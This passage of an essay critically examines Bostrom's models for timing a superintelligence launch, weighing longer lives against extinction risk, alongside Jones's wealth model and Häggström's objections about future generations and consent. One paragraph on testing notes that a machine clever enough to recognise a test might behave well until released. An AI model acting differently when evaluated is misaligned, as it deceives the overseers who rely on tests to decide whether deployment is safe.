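Bostrom then changed how the model values years of life. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 of today's years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Life after a successful launch might also be better than life now. And most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Health economists have estimated how quickly the value of extra years declines, and with the figure Bostrom used, a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much.

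The table adds these changes one at a time. The second column, derived from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never. The other columns give the waiting times he finds best when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What the model includes | Highest risk, now or never | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
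|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits change by only a few years, as Bostrom stressed. But a discount rate that economists would consider ordinary cuts the 97 per cent by more than half, because that figure gives full weight to years people would live many centuries from now.

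Averages also hide conflicts between people's interests. An eighty-five-year-old with cancer may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy student has time to wait for safer technology. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose. Many philosophers think that helping the badly off matters more than giving an equal benefit to people who are better off. Bostrom concluded that anyone who accepts this should usually want an earlier launch.

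Bostrom considered an opposing view, that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. On this view, the old would gain little from an early launch and the young could lose a great deal, so people should wait much longer. He suspected that the view appeals mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cited a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If very sick people want to keep living, healthy people of ninety presumably would too.

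### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time spent building the technology from any pause before its wide use. He expected safety research to speed up once the system was built, because researchers could test it and use it to help them. After a year or so they would have solved the easier problems, and progress would slow. In many of the cases he tried, the best plan was therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

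In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the machine is, so researchers keep testing it and launch it only when the results are good enough. This works better than choosing a date in advance. But Bostrom assumed that a dangerous machine usually fails its tests, whereas a machine clever enough to recognise a test might behave well until it was released. He also noted that tests help only if those in charge are willing to act on bad results. A company that had hurried to finish ahead of its rivals would find it hard to stop when those rivals were about to catch up, and Bostrom observed that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

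Bostrom listed many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armies, or build an enforcement system that leads to tyranny. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules. A pause that comes too early could discredit the idea of pausing before people need it, and a temporary pause could become permanent. These are serious dangers, but hurrying is also dangerous because it leaves less time to write the agreements that would make a late pause possible. He wrote that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

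### How much risk wealth alone would justify

Bostrom's case depends mostly on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for greater wealth. He imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep their gains.

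If another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and reduces their expected future years of life by 1 per cent, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones put the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of about six. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so the ratio rises, and they should switch off the AI once it reaches ten.

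How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption grows to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
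| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The case where γ is 2 shows why the results differ so much. If today's consumption is 1, a person's welfare in Jones's model is 7 − 1 / *c*, where *c* is consumption and death counts as zero. Welfare is 6 today and could never reach 7, however rich people became. Even unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction, and ordinary riches much less. Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 3, so they don't agree on whether a one in three risk is sensible. The danger of the AI matters just as much. If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, people should not use it at all in any of the three cases.

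Jones found, however, that large risks can be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer. That gain is measured in years of life, as the loss is, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. For people in rich countries, then, the promise to defeat disease and ageing is a much stronger reason to gamble with everyone's life than the promise of abundance, which is a weak one. Poorer people have more to gain from higher consumption, so Jones, like Bostrom, would expect them to accept more risk.

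### Whether future people count

Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains why philosophers are torn about whether such people should count. If we don't create someone who would have had a good life, no existing person is worse off, so there seems to be no victim. But that life could have contained the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives worth living, and it seems odd that losing billions of such lives would not matter at all.

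One reader who replied to Bostrom online argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on even a slim chance of immortality. If one had done so and failed, nobody alive today would have been born. This is a strong objection, although earlier generations had no technology with any real prospect of ending death. Jonas's rule against staking humanity would forbid the gamble in every generation.

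Even modest concern for the distant future would change the answer. Another reader, who reprogrammed the model, asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. People who think only of themselves would launch after eight months and could expect to live 1,120 more years. Those willing to make the sacrifice would wait eleven years and could still expect 1,008. The extra delay would cut the risk from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

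The same reader noticed that two very different events are equally bad under the simplest model. In one, a launch has a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody. In the other, it is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, and the rest live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both. The second is monstrous, but the first seems worse because it will probably leave no survivors to have children or remember the dead. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to distinguish between killing a random part of the population and letting a technology develop, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. His reply may explain why the second event is so repugnant, but it doesn't explain why anyone should find the first acceptable.

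*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* examines the person-affecting view without claiming that only existing people matter. Bostrom told readers that this view might be one part of a better theory, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. That approach is reasonable, but this part and the one he examined in 2003 lead to nearly opposite recommendations, and he has not explained how to combine them.

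### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI, argues that the calculation misrepresents even what existing people want. It measures a person's interests almost entirely by the length and quality of that person's own life, but people also want their children to grow up, their countries to survive and their work to last. Häggström suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of extinction they would accept for a thousand years of life, most would not say 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, but would think you were mad.

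Bostrom did consider the wishes people have for others. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thought these wishes would roughly cancel out. This may be true within a family, but Häggström points out that the argument covers only people alive today. No opposite wish cancels the wish for humanity to continue. The calculation also leaves out the value of existing languages, cities and traditions, which would disappear with the people who keep them going. Bostrom agreed that people prefer that the world not end, but left that preference for a separate analysis of existential risk.

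It is unclear how strong that preference is. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain to compare a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse than the step from no deaths to 80 per cent. Among others asked to suppose that survivors would go on to a long future far better than the present, about three quarters did. So a belief in utopia can make people more cautious, because the better they expect the future to be, the more they have to lose by rushing towards it.

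### Whether the longer lives would arrive

The model assumes that a superintelligence will either kill everyone or make everyone young. Bostrom said he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate how much risk a long life could outweigh. A much smaller gain would justify far less risk.

The treatment might also reach only a few people. If it went to just 3,000 billionaires, as one reader imagined, the average person would gain less than five hours of life, which would justify almost no risk. This example is extreme, since most medicines become cheaper with time. But everyone would share the danger immediately, while the benefits might take decades to spread.

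Another reader objected that death is not the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence could keep people alive in misery, or obey a small group that enslaved everyone else. If, in the extreme case, failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent. On the other hand, Bostrom noted that a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make the gamble somewhat better than his model suggests.

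The heart patient has no other treatment, but people might be able to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that this would change his answer considerably. He calculated that if we became confident that medicine would cut deaths from ageing by 90 per cent within five years, we could wait fifty years for safer AI and lose fewer lives than in ten years at today's rates. He pointed out that research on ageing has been slow so far. But he modelled the breakthrough only as a possible event, not as a goal governments could pursue instead of superintelligence. Narrower AI systems might help to achieve it, and a successful programme would save lives whether or not anyone built a superintelligence.

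### Who may accept the risk

Häggström's most important complaint is that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He had already argued in his 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that nobody should expose the whole world to such a danger without its informed consent. He thinks developers need the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everybody, since that would amount to a ban.

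When another reader complained that the surgery comparison left out the patient's preferences, Bostrom replied that a patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. He said the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. He is right that working out the odds is separate from choosing, but his comparison also makes the lack of consent more obvious. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would greatly increase his life expectancy. A few companies building superintelligence would in effect be operating on eight billion people at once, and if the operation failed, those who had refused would die with everyone else.

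Refusing the risk also affects other people. If a majority votes to wait ten years, hundreds of millions of people will die during the wait, and some of them would have taken the risk. Their complaint deserves an answer, and it is the best argument for putting far more money into medicine and safety research during any delay. But it does not entitle them to the launch, just as someone with a failing heart has a strong claim to treatment but not to one that might kill all her neighbours.

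A vote in favour would not fully settle the matter, because a majority cannot consent to a risk for those who voted against it. Nearly a third of the world's people are under eighteen, so most of them could not vote, although Bostrom's analysis implies that the young should usually want to wait longest.
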